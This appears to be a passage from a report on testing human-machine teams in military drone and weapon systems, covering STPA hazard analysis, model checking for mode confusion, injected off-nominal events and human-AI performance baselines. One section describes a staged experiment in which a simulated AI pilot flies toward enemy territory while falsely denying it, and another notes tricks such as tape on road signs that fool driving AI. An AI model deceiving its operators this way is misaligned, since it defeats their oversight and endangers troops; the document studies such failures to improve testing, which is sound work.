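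STPA starts from the harm to avoid and works down to the commands that could cause it. Analysts identify losses and hazards, draw the system's control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. A loss scenario can include a broken part as one possible cause.

### A worked example: handing over a weapon

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries one guided bomb and flies with a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot starts an attack run, and the uncrewed aircraft will drop the bomb at a planned point unless someone sets a *hold*. During the mission, authority over the weapon passes from the pilot to a ground controller, a soldier who can see the target area.

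In the first step, analysts list the losses, which can be anything that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. Here they are death or injury to friendly troops or civilians, and failure of the mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. This system has two:

- H1: The aircraft drops the bomb while friendly troops or civilians are in the danger area.
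- H2: The aircraft cannot strike an approved target when troops need it to.

Neither hazard includes a cause, such as a dead radio or a distracted controller. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which here has four levels. At the top, a mission commander assigns the target and orders the transfer. The pilot and the ground controller share the second level and can talk by radio, but neither commands the other. Their stations both connect to the third level, the weapon software on the aircraft, which accepts commands to start a run or to set or lift a hold only from the station that has authority. At the bottom is the release mechanism, which the software controls. The software sends status back to both stations, showing which has authority, whether a run is active and whether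 a hold is in place, and the pilot and the controller report to the commander.

Analysts also list what each person or machine is responsible for and what information each one needs. The ground controller must keep the bomb from falling near friendly troops, and so needs to know where those troops are and whether a hold is in place.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table lists them for the ground controller's hold command after the transfer.

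| Way | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not set a hold when a run is active and a friendly patrol is in the danger area | H1 |
| Given | The controller sets a hold when the danger area is clear and troops need the strike at once | H2 |
| Mistimed | The controller sets a hold for the patrol too late for the software to stop the release | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The controller lifts the hold before the whole patrol has left the danger area | H1 |

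Each entry includes the situation that makes the command unsafe, because a hold that protects a patrol in one run could leave troops without help in another. The entry describes the actual situation, not what the controller believes, because a false belief is a possible cause of the unsafe command and analysts identify causes in the next step. Analysts also keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. For example, the pilot might see the patrol and warn the controller by radio, but might also be looking elsewhere.

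In the fourth step, analysts explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe command. The person or machine giving it may have failed physically, followed a poor procedure or rule, received an unsafe command from someone else, or had a wrong picture of the situation. In the first row of the table, the controller could have a wrong picture even though all the equipment works.

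Sixty seconds before the release point, the pilot sees a friendly patrol near the target, sets a hold and tells the controller by radio. Twenty seconds later the commander orders the transfer, and both stations carry it out correctly. The software then clears the pilot's hold, because its designers did not want a station without authority to be able to block the weapon. The controller's screen correctly shows an active run and no hold. But the controller has just heard about the hold, assumes it will last until someone lifts it, and watches the patrol instead of the screen. The aircraft reaches the release point and drops the bomb.

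An engineer using FMEA might worry about a failed radio or a blank screen and add a spare of each, but neither spare would have restored the hold.

### From the scenario to a test event

The designers could change the software before any trial so that a hold stays in force after the transfer until the controller lifts it. But a controller who didn't know about an inherited hold might then be unable to strike in time, which is the second hazard. The trial should therefore test both versions, with a simulated bomb.

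In each run, a patrol enters the danger area 60 seconds before the release point and stays there for two minutes. Once the pilot has set a hold, the commander orders the transfer. Testers record whether a hold is in place at the release point, who set it, and whether the controller looked at the hold indicator. Afterwards they ask the controller what happened to the pilot's hold. If the pilot never sets a hold, the run has not tested the scenario, so testers should count it separately.

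Some controllers may fail because they are slow, not because they have a false belief. Testers can check this by adding runs in which the patrol appears just after the transfer, so no earlier hold can mislead the controller, with the same time left to act. If controllers nearly always stop the release in those runs but often fail when the software has cleared a hold, the false belief is the likely cause. Further runs with an urgent target and an inherited hold would test the second hazard.

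Software can partly automate turning an STPA into tests. In a dissertation, Abdulkhaleq developed algorithms that derive unsafe software scenarios from an STPA and generate test cases from the results. In the weapon example, such a test might confirm that the software clears a hold at every transfer, as its designers intended. Testers would still need a person at the controller's station to find out whether anyone notices that the hold has been cleared.

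### Extensions for people and teams

Basic STPA treats people much like other parts of the system. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that training, procedures and past experience affect a person's decisions, but an analyst may need more help working out how. Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014) and Megan France's *Engineering for humans* (2017), both MIT theses, extend the method for human controllers. More detail about the person can change the test. If the ground controller's false belief comes from the pilot's radio message, testers should include that message. If it comes from years with an older aircraft that kept its holds, they should recruit controllers who have used that aircraft.

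Other extensions deal with several people or machines that depend on each other. Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) added steps to work out how poor coordination could lead to unsafe commands. The method, STPA-Coordination, gives analysts four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to check. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, much the same things Klein and colleagues thought partners in joint work need from each other. Johnson tried the method on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, and used a related method to reanalyse a Patriot friendly-fire accident from 2003.

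The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has since applied STPA-Coordination to a five-day course for drone operators. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, describe operators who managed up to three drones and alternated between assigning the drones' tasks and handling launches, landings and batteries. Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly when switching roles. Frequent alerts about new detections also led them to miss some cues. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when links failed or batteries ran low, but operators were still unsure which sensor would take priority and whether a drone would continue its task.

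Stensrud and colleagues say that STPA-Coordination was more complete than informal analysis could be. However, they used it because they had already seen coordination problems on the course. Their work shows that the method can organise such observations and turn them into changes to training and displays, but not that an analyst who had never watched the course would have predicted the same problems.

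STPA-Teaming, the method in Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), looks for unsafe combinations of commands. It covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Suppose the designers of the armed aircraft let both the pilot and the controller set and lift holds. If a patrol is in danger and each expects the other to set a hold, there is a gap. If the controller sets a hold and the pilot lifts it, their authority overlaps. Basic STPA would list each person's missing hold separately, although the bomb falls only if both are missing.

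The number of combinations grows quickly. If three people can each give or withhold two commands, there are 64 (2⁶) combinations, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that starts with more abstract combinations to keep the work manageable.

An AI system can also give good advice in a form that people cannot use. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for such problems early in design. They draw the human and the machine as two loops instead of using STPA. Each loop observes, makes sense of the situation, decides and acts. Wherever information passes between the loops, the analyst considers how the machine's output could be poor and how the person might use it. For example, the output might be inaccurate, biased or unstable (changing greatly after a small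 change in the input), and the person might misuse it or stop using it.

Their invented example is an AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may ignore it from then on, or may accept it without understanding it. A score for the quality of each landing order would not reveal either problem. A tester could test for this instability in a trial by making small changes to the arrival times and counting how often the recommendation changes before the controller can act on it. Larwood and colleagues don't claim that their list of problems is complete, and their example cannot show whether the method would find more problems than STPA.

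### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. In one of the comparisons with published details, *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) applied STPA to TCAS II, which helps airliners avoid collisions. The research organisation MITRE had already analysed the system with a *fault tree*, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson considered the fault tree first-rate but found the STPA analysis more comprehensive. Johnson and Kopeikin also report that their extensions found problems that earlier hazard analyses of the same systems had missed.

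All these comparisons come from people who developed the methods, and Leveson supervised both theses. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better. If one method produces 100 scenarios and another 300, the extra 200 are useful only if some of them could really happen and the designers have not already dealt with them. A fairer comparison would give independent teams the same documents and hours, then check which team had predicted the failures that occurred in later trials. Leveson and Thomas mention cases close to this, in which analysts did not know about an accident and only STPA identified its cause. These cases would be stronger evidence than a count of scenarios, but the handbook does not describe them and refers readers to workshop presentations.

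The results also depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas say the four ways a command can be unsafe are provably complete, but an analyst still has to think of the situations in which each could occur. An analyst who never considers a transfer during an active run won't find the cleared hold. Thomas writes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024) that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In his later slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), he proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

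A related project at NASA suggests that beginners can at least complete this kind of analysis. In *Analyzing a Midair Collision Over the Hudson River*, Brown and Holloway describe how a student on a ten-week internship used STAMP to analyse a 2009 collision, to test whether someone could learn the model from published work alone. But the student started with a full accident report, whereas an analyst working on a new weapon has to imagine the accident. One student's analysis also can't show whether a second student would find the same causes. An army could check this by having two teams analyse the same system separately. If team A finds 40 scenarios, team B finds 50 and only 20 appear on both lists, team A has missed 30 that team B found, team B has missed 20 that team A found, and both have probably missed others.

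STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability of failure would be misleading because software and people don't fail at random as worn parts do. This is a reasonable objection to a made-up number, but a tester with 30 runs still has to choose among hundreds of scenarios. If five people or machines can each give four commands, and analysts find one unsafe situation for each of the four ways each command can be unsafe, there are 80 unsafe control actions. With three causes for each, there are 240 scenarios.

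Testers can shorten the list of scenarios by starting with those that lead to the worst losses, since STPA links every unsafe control action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. Designers can remove some scenarios by changing the system, and engineers can test others without a crew. Testers should give priority in the trial to scenarios whose outcome depends on what an operator notices or believes.

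### Comparing an autopilot with a pilot's beliefs

Analysts can check for some false beliefs more thoroughly by computer. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, started from an incident in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain entered that altitude, which armed *altitude capture*, a setting that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen altitude.

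Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off. It switched from the climb mode to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain increased the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into a climb mode, but altitude capture was still disarmed, so the autopilot would not level off on its own. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

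Rushby, a computer scientist, described the autopilot by its current mode and whether altitude capture was armed. He then described a pilot who believes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The machine and the pilot agree if this condition holds:

pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is levelling off)

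"Or" matters because the aircraft will stop at the right altitude in either case. Rushby gave both descriptions to a program that tries every possible order of events and reports any that break the condition. It found the sequence from the simulator in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Pilot believes capture is on? | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | Yes |
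| Pilot arms capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | Climb | No | Yes | No |

Leveson and E. Palmer had analysed the incident by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added this change to his model, the program found a new problem. If the pilot set the autopilot to hold the current altitude during the climb, capture would turn off without the pilot expecting it. Rushby reversed that part of the change, and the next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button during levelling off would believe capture was off even though the aircraft continued to level off. He then changed the model so that the button had no effect at that point, and the program found no further disagreements.

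Leveson and Palmer had warned that their solution might interfere with other autopilot functions. A designer could easily fix the first problem, retest only the original incident, and miss the new problems the fix created. Once the model exists, rerunning the whole search takes minutes, so developers could do it after every software update that changes a system's modes.

### What the search proves

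When the program finds that the modelled machine and the modelled pilot can disagree, it lists the events that lead to the disagreement, and testers can use that list as a script for a trial. If it finds no disagreement, it has proved that the two models can never disagree. A trial couldn't show this, because it couldn't cover every sequence of events. But the proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as the models are accurate, and Rushby says he didn't know whether his model matched the real autopilot.

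The description of the pilot is harder to check. In the weapon example, an analyst might assume that the ground controller expects a hold to survive the transfer. The program would then find the problem in two steps: the pilot sets a hold, and authority passes to the controller. If the analyst instead assumed that the controller knows a transfer clears holds, the program would find nothing wrong with the same software.

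Rushby thinks analysts can look for designs that conflict with plausible beliefs, such as those a training manual would encourage, without knowing exactly what any particular operator believes. For the armed aircraft, testers could ask a dozen controllers what happens to a hold at a transfer and run the search once for each different answer. Rushby also suggests checking the beliefs that suit one aircraft against another, to find what pilots should learn when they change types. A similar check might have identified the lever at Nogales as a problem for a pilot who had mostly flown a drone without one.

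Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. The program then found many disagreements. He added a light that showed whether capture was armed and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With the light, the corrected autopilot did only what the pilot would expect after each action.

This result assumes that the pilot always looks at the light and understands it. In the eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, nine pilots looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Rushby's model also treats checking the light and acting as a single step, but in the simulator the mode changed only a tenth of a second before the captain acted, too late for anyone to read a display and respond. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined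 the exhaustive search with a simulation that includes time. Rushby acknowledges that his original method can't detect problems caused by overloading an operator's attention, so a design that passes the search could still overwhelm a busy crew.

He also knew what had gone wrong before he built the model. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that both his analysis and Leveson and Palmer's were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. The search reproduced a known surprise, which is easier than predicting a new one, although it also found problems in the proposed solution that the earlier analysis had not reported. Developers of a military system could set a harder test by modelling the system before its first trial and listing the surprises the search predicts. They could then count how many of the listed surprises crews run into, and how many unlisted ones.

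## Human-in-the-loop trials with injected off-nominal events

Testers can take the surprises that an analysis predicts and stage them as off-nominal events in an otherwise ordinary mission, live or in a simulator. They record whether the crew notices the event, how long this takes and whether the crew gets the mission back on track.

Suppose an army wants to test a drone whose pilot and camera operator use a target-recognition aid. Testers could take the events to inject from past accidents, an STPA hazard analysis, or crews' accounts of what has surprised them. The table gives an example of each of five kinds of event.

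| Kind of event | What the testers do | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output that looks right | Make the aid label a tractor as an armoured vehicle | The crew questions the label | The crew reports a tractor |
| Silent mode change | Switch the camera from following a vehicle to watching a fixed point | The crew names the new mode | The vehicle is back in view |
| Lost link | Block all commands for 90 seconds | The crew says the link is down | The crew predicts the drone's route and warns other aircraft |
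| Conflicting sources | Show a friendly patrol on the map 500 metres from where it reports itself by radio | The crew notices the mismatch | The crew finds the patrol's true position before anyone fires |
| Handoff at a bad moment | Order a transfer to another station while an alarm is sounding | Both crews agree on who has control | The crew in control deals with the alarm |

A lost link usually sets off a warning, so it mainly tests whether the crew understands the problem and responds well. A silent mode change or a plausible wrong label also tests whether the crew notices the problem. Every event must give the crew some evidence of the problem. Testers can check beforehand that operators who know the label may be wrong can recognise the mislabelled tractor.

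### Building surprises into a mission

NASA researchers developed a method for arranging such events while testing displays that help pilots taxi around airports. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, describe engineers with two opposite habits. One team wanted to demonstrate the benefits of a new system and allowed unexpected events only in the last run, for fear of contaminating the normal data. Two other teams were testing alerting systems and planned to trigger an alert in all or about 90 percent of runs, to avoid wasting simulator time. Participants in such trials soon learn to wait for the alert, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond when they are busy with something else.

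Foyle and Hooey recommend making about 80 to 90 percent of runs normal. Participants then have reason to expect the system to work, and testers have a baseline. If a taxiing pilot slows from 15 knots to 12 in a patch of fog, the fog has reduced the speed by 20 percent. Testers can also compare the minutes before an event with the same part of a normal run, to check that the participant was doing the job properly when the event occurred.

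Testers then rate how much each event would disrupt the participant and later runs. Foyle and Hooey rated a mistaken taxi instruction as a mild disruption because controllers often amend instructions in real operations. They gave the highest rating to a fault that showed the captain a different route from the one on the display both pilots shared, because it could start an argument and make the crew distrust the system. One first officer did sharply tell the captain to communicate more. They saved this event for the final run. Milder events can go into earlier runs, and a run can include two if the less disruptive one comes first.

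Training should explain unfamiliar signals without giving away the test event. The NASA pilots practised stopping at special taxiway lights because they might not have known what the lights meant. They did not practise avoiding an aircraft that cut across their route. Foyle and Hooey warn that after more than two or three such encounters in a day, pilots start looking for the next one. For the drone, testers could teach operators what a lost-link warning means without revealing that they plan to cut the link.

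The crew's beliefs about the trial also matter. *Test Scenarios for Rare Events* (Newman and Foyle, 2003) describes a flight experiment in which pilots thought the researchers were measuring how accurately they could navigate. A safety pilot closed a valve, and two instruments slowly failed. The pilots said afterwards that the failure had surprised them. In another experiment, helicopter pilots knew they were on a simulator training exercise, so they probably expected an engine failure. An army could truthfully tell drone crews that it is measuring search performance, and get their consent to a trial that may include faults. Afterwards, it should explain the full purpose and ask each crew what they had expected.

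Testers should trigger an off-nominal event when the crew reaches a certain point in the work, rather than at a fixed time. If the camera changes mode ten minutes into every mission, one operator may be following a vehicle while another is looking at an empty road. Crews also talk to each other between runs, so testers may need several versions of the mission to keep the event unexpected.

To help explain failures, testers can add runs in which they warn the crew about the event just before it happens. If warned crews cope well and unwarned crews don't, the unwarned crews probably failed to notice or recognise the event. If both do badly, they may lack the training or the controls to deal with it.

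Some common tests don't check whether the operator notices the problem. Newman and Foyle describe trials in which a pilot closes their eyes while a safety pilot puts the aircraft into an extreme position. The first pilot then opens their eyes and recovers. This can show which display helps recovery, but not whether a pilot would have noticed the aircraft tipping over. Testers should therefore record detection and recovery separately, with a deadline for each that comes from the mission. If a vehicle will leave the picture in 20 seconds, a crew that takes a minute to notice the camera's mode has failed.

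### How often pilots miss the unexpected

Most experiments include too few surprises to measure a miss rate precisely. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies that used realistic flight simulations. On average, pilots missed 32 percent of the unexpected events, which included an aircraft on the runway and a warning light in the cockpit. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), a companion analysis of 26 studies, notes that the events were clearly visible to anyone who expected them and looked in the right place.

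| Share of events missed | First event a pilot met | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 48% | 29% |
| Events outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Events inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Averaging miss rates over several events can hide the difference between the first event and later ones. If every crew faced five events and missed them at the overall rates in the table, the average would be about 33 percent, even though crews missed nearly half of the first events. The miss rate for first events is probably the better guide to how often crews will miss a rare event in service.

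The table also shows that surprise made no difference inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect instrument warnings from real flying, so the first one in a trial does not truly surprise them. Outside the window, some of the difference may come from a display that shows the planned route as a tunnel in the sky, which keeps pilots' eyes on the instruments. Many studies of first outside events used this display, and pilots missed 55 percent of those events with it and 33 percent without it.

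Wrong instructions were particularly hard to catch when they arrived by text alone. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 69 percent of mistaken air traffic instructions sent this way, compared with 38 percent of those sent by both text and voice. When the instruction was possible but inappropriate, such as turning onto an occupied taxiway, pilots missed 85 percent by text alone and 50 percent with voice. For impossible instructions, such as climbing to an altitude below the aircraft, the figures were 54 and 44 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Testers who inject only impossible instructions could therefore conclude that a text display is safer than it is.

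These rates may not apply to a drone crew, because many of the studies used a single pilot, and a second person might notice some of the events that one pilot misses. The studies also differed in their displays, tasks and participants, so comparisons between groups of studies are less reliable than comparisons within one experiment.

Wickens and colleagues also tested a computer model that predicts where pilots look based on how conspicuous each part of the scene is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often something happens there and how important it is. The model's predicted miss rates were within 14 percentage points of the pooled results in all six conditions compared. The model counts an event as missed if the eyes don't reach it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers chose that limit partly because it matched the pooled results best, so the comparison was not a fully independent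 test. An army could still use such a model to pick the two or three displays most worth trying with crews, but the model predicts only whether someone notices an event, not what they do next.

### The Arizona State drone teams

Researchers at Arizona State University studied what 22 three-member teams did when a machine teammate went wrong (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*). In each team, a navigator planned the route, a pilot flew a simulated drone and a photographer photographed targets. They communicated only by text.

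The navigators and photographers were 44 people from the university community. The researchers told them the pilot was a synthetic agent, but the pilot was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. This set-up, known as the Wizard of Oz method, let the researchers stage failures without building an AI pilot. It can show how people respond to an agent's mistakes, but not how often a real agent would make them.

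Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. The researchers injected three types of failure:

- In an *automation failure*, the display that the pilot and photographer shared stopped working properly. It normally gave the current and next waypoints and the time and distance to the target. To overcome the failure, the team had to exchange the information by message and take a good photograph within 400 seconds.
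- In an *autonomy failure*, the synthetic pilot misunderstood a message or misjudged what the team had done so far. Its teammates had to keep sending the correct information. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* adds that the pilot could give false information or take a wrong action, and that the time limits took account of how difficult each failure was.
- In a *simulated cyber-attack*, the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. The navigator or photographer had to notice and alert an intelligence officer, played by an experimenter. The attack happened once, in the last ten minutes of the final mission. During training, the researchers had warned navigators to avoid that waypoint.

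The Arizona State researchers found that, across the missions, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and did poorly against the attack. Practice may have helped more with a faulty display because the gap was easy to see, while a confident but mistaken message gave teams less reason to look for a problem. The mission with the attack was also busier than the others, so it's unclear how much of the poor performance came from the pilot's false denials and how much from workload.

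Teams also trusted the synthetic pilot less after the tenth mission than after the fourth, whether their performance was low, medium or high. Every team experienced failures, and the second trust questionnaire came after the attack. The fall in trust could therefore have come from the earlier failures, from the attack alone or from longer experience with a pilot that had a limited vocabulary. A comparison group that flew ten missions without failures would have helped separate these explanations.

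McNeese and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a real software agent was the pilot. Teams with the agent performed as well overall as all-human teams, but communicated and coordinated less well. In a third group, a trained experimenter flew the drone, and those teams overcame more of the unexpected problems than either other group. Since the navigators and photographers had the same jobs in all three groups, the way the pilot shares information seems to affect how well the other two cope with a surprise. Testing the navigator or photographer alone would not reveal this.

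### How many crews a trial needs

A crew can be truly surprised about once, so the number of crews matters more than the number of events. If a proportion p of crews would fail and the trial uses n crews, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 10 percent, a trial with 24 crews has a 92 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If all 24 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 12 percent, the 95 percent upper bound. The exact formula for this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of crews, and 3/n approximates it.

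| Crews | Chance of seeing a failure if 10% of crews would fail | Chance if 2% would fail | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 15% | 31% |
| 24 | 92% | 38% | 12% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 70% | 5% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 2% |

Small trials are therefore good at finding common problems but do little to rule out rare ones. In the Boeing 747 study, 16 of 20 pilots failed to make sure in time that the right mode was active. At that rate, a trial with only three pilots would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one failure. A developer could find such a problem in an afternoon with a rough prototype, long before an army could assemble 24 crews.

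A trial in which a crew fails also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If one of 24 crews fails, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 21 percent.

It is tempting to get more data by giving each crew more events. Newman and Foyle describe an experiment with 12 pilots who each met 16 events, for a total of 192. The pilots missed 36 percent of events with a display projected in front of the windscreen and 26 percent with a display on the instrument panel. But results from the same pilot tend to be alike, because some pilots are more observant than others. If each crew meets m events and r is the correlation between results from the same crew, the events are worth only this many independent ones:

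total events / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the correlation were 0.2, a figure invented for illustration, the 192 events would provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. Most of the events would also involve pilots who had already learned to expect trouble. In an older experiment, pilots reacted faster the second time an aircraft blocked the runway.

Testers who want to try all five kinds of drone event can vary the order between crews, so that each kind comes first for some of them. With 25 crews, five would meet each kind first. If 10 percent of crews would fail at a particular event when it surprised them, testers would have only a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one failure among five crews. An army may do better to choose the one or two most dangerous events for the first surprise and use the others later in the mission, when they can still expose weak displays or procedures.

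These calculations assume that the crews are independent and resemble the people who will use the system. Twenty-four crews from one squadron may share an instructor who taught them all to check the camera's mode. If so, their success doesn't show that other squadrons would cope.

### Artificial events and suspicious crews

Basing injected events on real incidents helps testers avoid ones that would never happen in service. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* describes airline crew scenarios built from disturbances that often appear in safety reports. The crews received ordinary flight paperwork and used their company-supplied tablets. A new drone has no incident record, but testers can draw on reports from older drones and ask crews whether each event is believable.

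Crews may also expect trouble because they know they are in a trial. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which 18 pilots faced a stall, a dangerous change in wind and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and followed procedures less well when the event surprised them. But surprise is hard to arrange. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes a study that included extra scenarios meant to cause surprise, because the researchers expected that surprising enough pilots would be difficult.

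This makes a failure in a trial more informative than a success. If crews who suspect a trick still miss a silent mode change, crews on a routine night watch will probably miss it too. Newman and Foyle report an experiment in which pilots knew that every approach would include an anomaly and still missed some significant ones. But if suspicious crews all catch the mode change, testers can't conclude that unsuspecting crews would.

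### Simulators and live trials

A simulator is the obvious place to stage dangerous events, but people may behave differently there. Newman and Foyle compare cases in which a display projected in front of the pilot did not line up with the real scene. In a simulator, every pilot ignored the display and flew visually to the runway. In real flights to catch objects in mid-air, pilots followed the display and ignored the view outside, which created a hazard. The tasks and equipment also differed, so the simulator may not account for all of the difference in behavior. Still, an army that saw only the simulator results might have concluded that the misalignment was harmless.

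Much of the research on human-machine teams has a similar weakness. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real-world conditions.

For a live drone trial, testers can simulate a fault on the crew's screens while the aircraft works normally. A safety crew at another station would see the true data and take over if the drone came too close to people or other aircraft. The weapon would be a dummy. Taking over is itself a handoff, so the safety crew should practise it before the trial. Testers should also decide in advance when the safety crew will step in, and count every intervention as a failure to recover, because a cautious safety crew could otherwise make a dangerous system look harmless.

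Some events, such as blocking all control of a heavy drone near a town, are too dangerous to stage in flight even with these precautions. Testers could run those in a simulator, and run a milder version, such as a short loss of link over an empty range, both in the simulator and in the air. If crews respond similarly to the milder event in both settings, the simulator results for the severe one are more credible, though still not certain.

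### Events nobody thought to include

A script can include only events that someone has imagined. This is a particular problem for AI, which can fail in ways that a person would not think of. The National Academies cite a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light. They call such weaknesses blind spots and want better methods for testing human-AI teams at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do.

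Testers could let other people choose some of the events. For example, an opposing team could study the target-recognition aid for a day and then disguise vehicles, build decoys or park in unusual places. The National Academies describe a case in which a small piece of tape on a road sign led a Tesla to drive at 85 miles an hour instead of 35. An opposing team might find a similar trick that the testers had missed.

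If the opponents can do as they like, each crew will face different events, and testers can't easily compare the results. Testers can instead use this free play to find problems, then repeat the most serious ones with new crews under the same conditions. For example, if a disguise fooled the aid and one crew during free play, testers would make it a scripted event for the next 24 crews.

The National Academies expect users to keep finding problems during operations, however careful the testing, and recommend a shared record of unexpected behaviour. Before the next software update goes out, testers could turn each new entry into an injected event and try it with crews who haven't heard about it.

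## Measuring joint performance and writing it into acceptance criteria

Injected events show whether crews catch particular problems, but a buyer also needs a standard for accepting the system and should set it before the trial. If the contract specifies only a detection rate for the algorithm, the developer has little reason to care what operators do with its output. The contract can instead specify a result that operators and the aid must achieve together. A developer with an accurate algorithm can then still fail, but can also improve the result without touching the algorithm, for example by changing the display.

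*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) argues that scores centred on the model hide how its behaviour varies across users, workflows and settings. A single average score for the whole team can hide the same variation.

### What to compare the team with

A joint score needs a baseline, which could be the operators alone, the aid alone, or whichever of these did better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people, AI and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

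g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences would be about six points and two points.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team studied using the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

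| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Ceiling if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is an added calculation of how often the person, the AI or both would be right. People would reach that accuracy if they always knew which answer to trust. The participants came close with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which would explain the difference.

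The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Labelling a vehicle as military or civilian belongs to the first type, and drafting a battle plan is closer to the second.

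Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The new analysis left out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so the 2024 results are probably a better guide to target recognition and the 2026 results to planning software.

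In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis set this division in advance, too few to show a reliable effect. Explaining the AI's advice had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis but was associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons can't establish causes, because experiments that divide the work or explain the AI's advice may differ from the rest in other ways.

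If an army's rules require a person to decide, it can't field the aid alone, so operators alone are the minimum baseline for the team. Testers should still score the aid alone on the same cases. If operators alone are right 80 percent of the time, the aid 95 percent and the team 88 percent, the team beats the baseline, but operators are rejecting a lot of good advice.

### How Joint Activity Testing works

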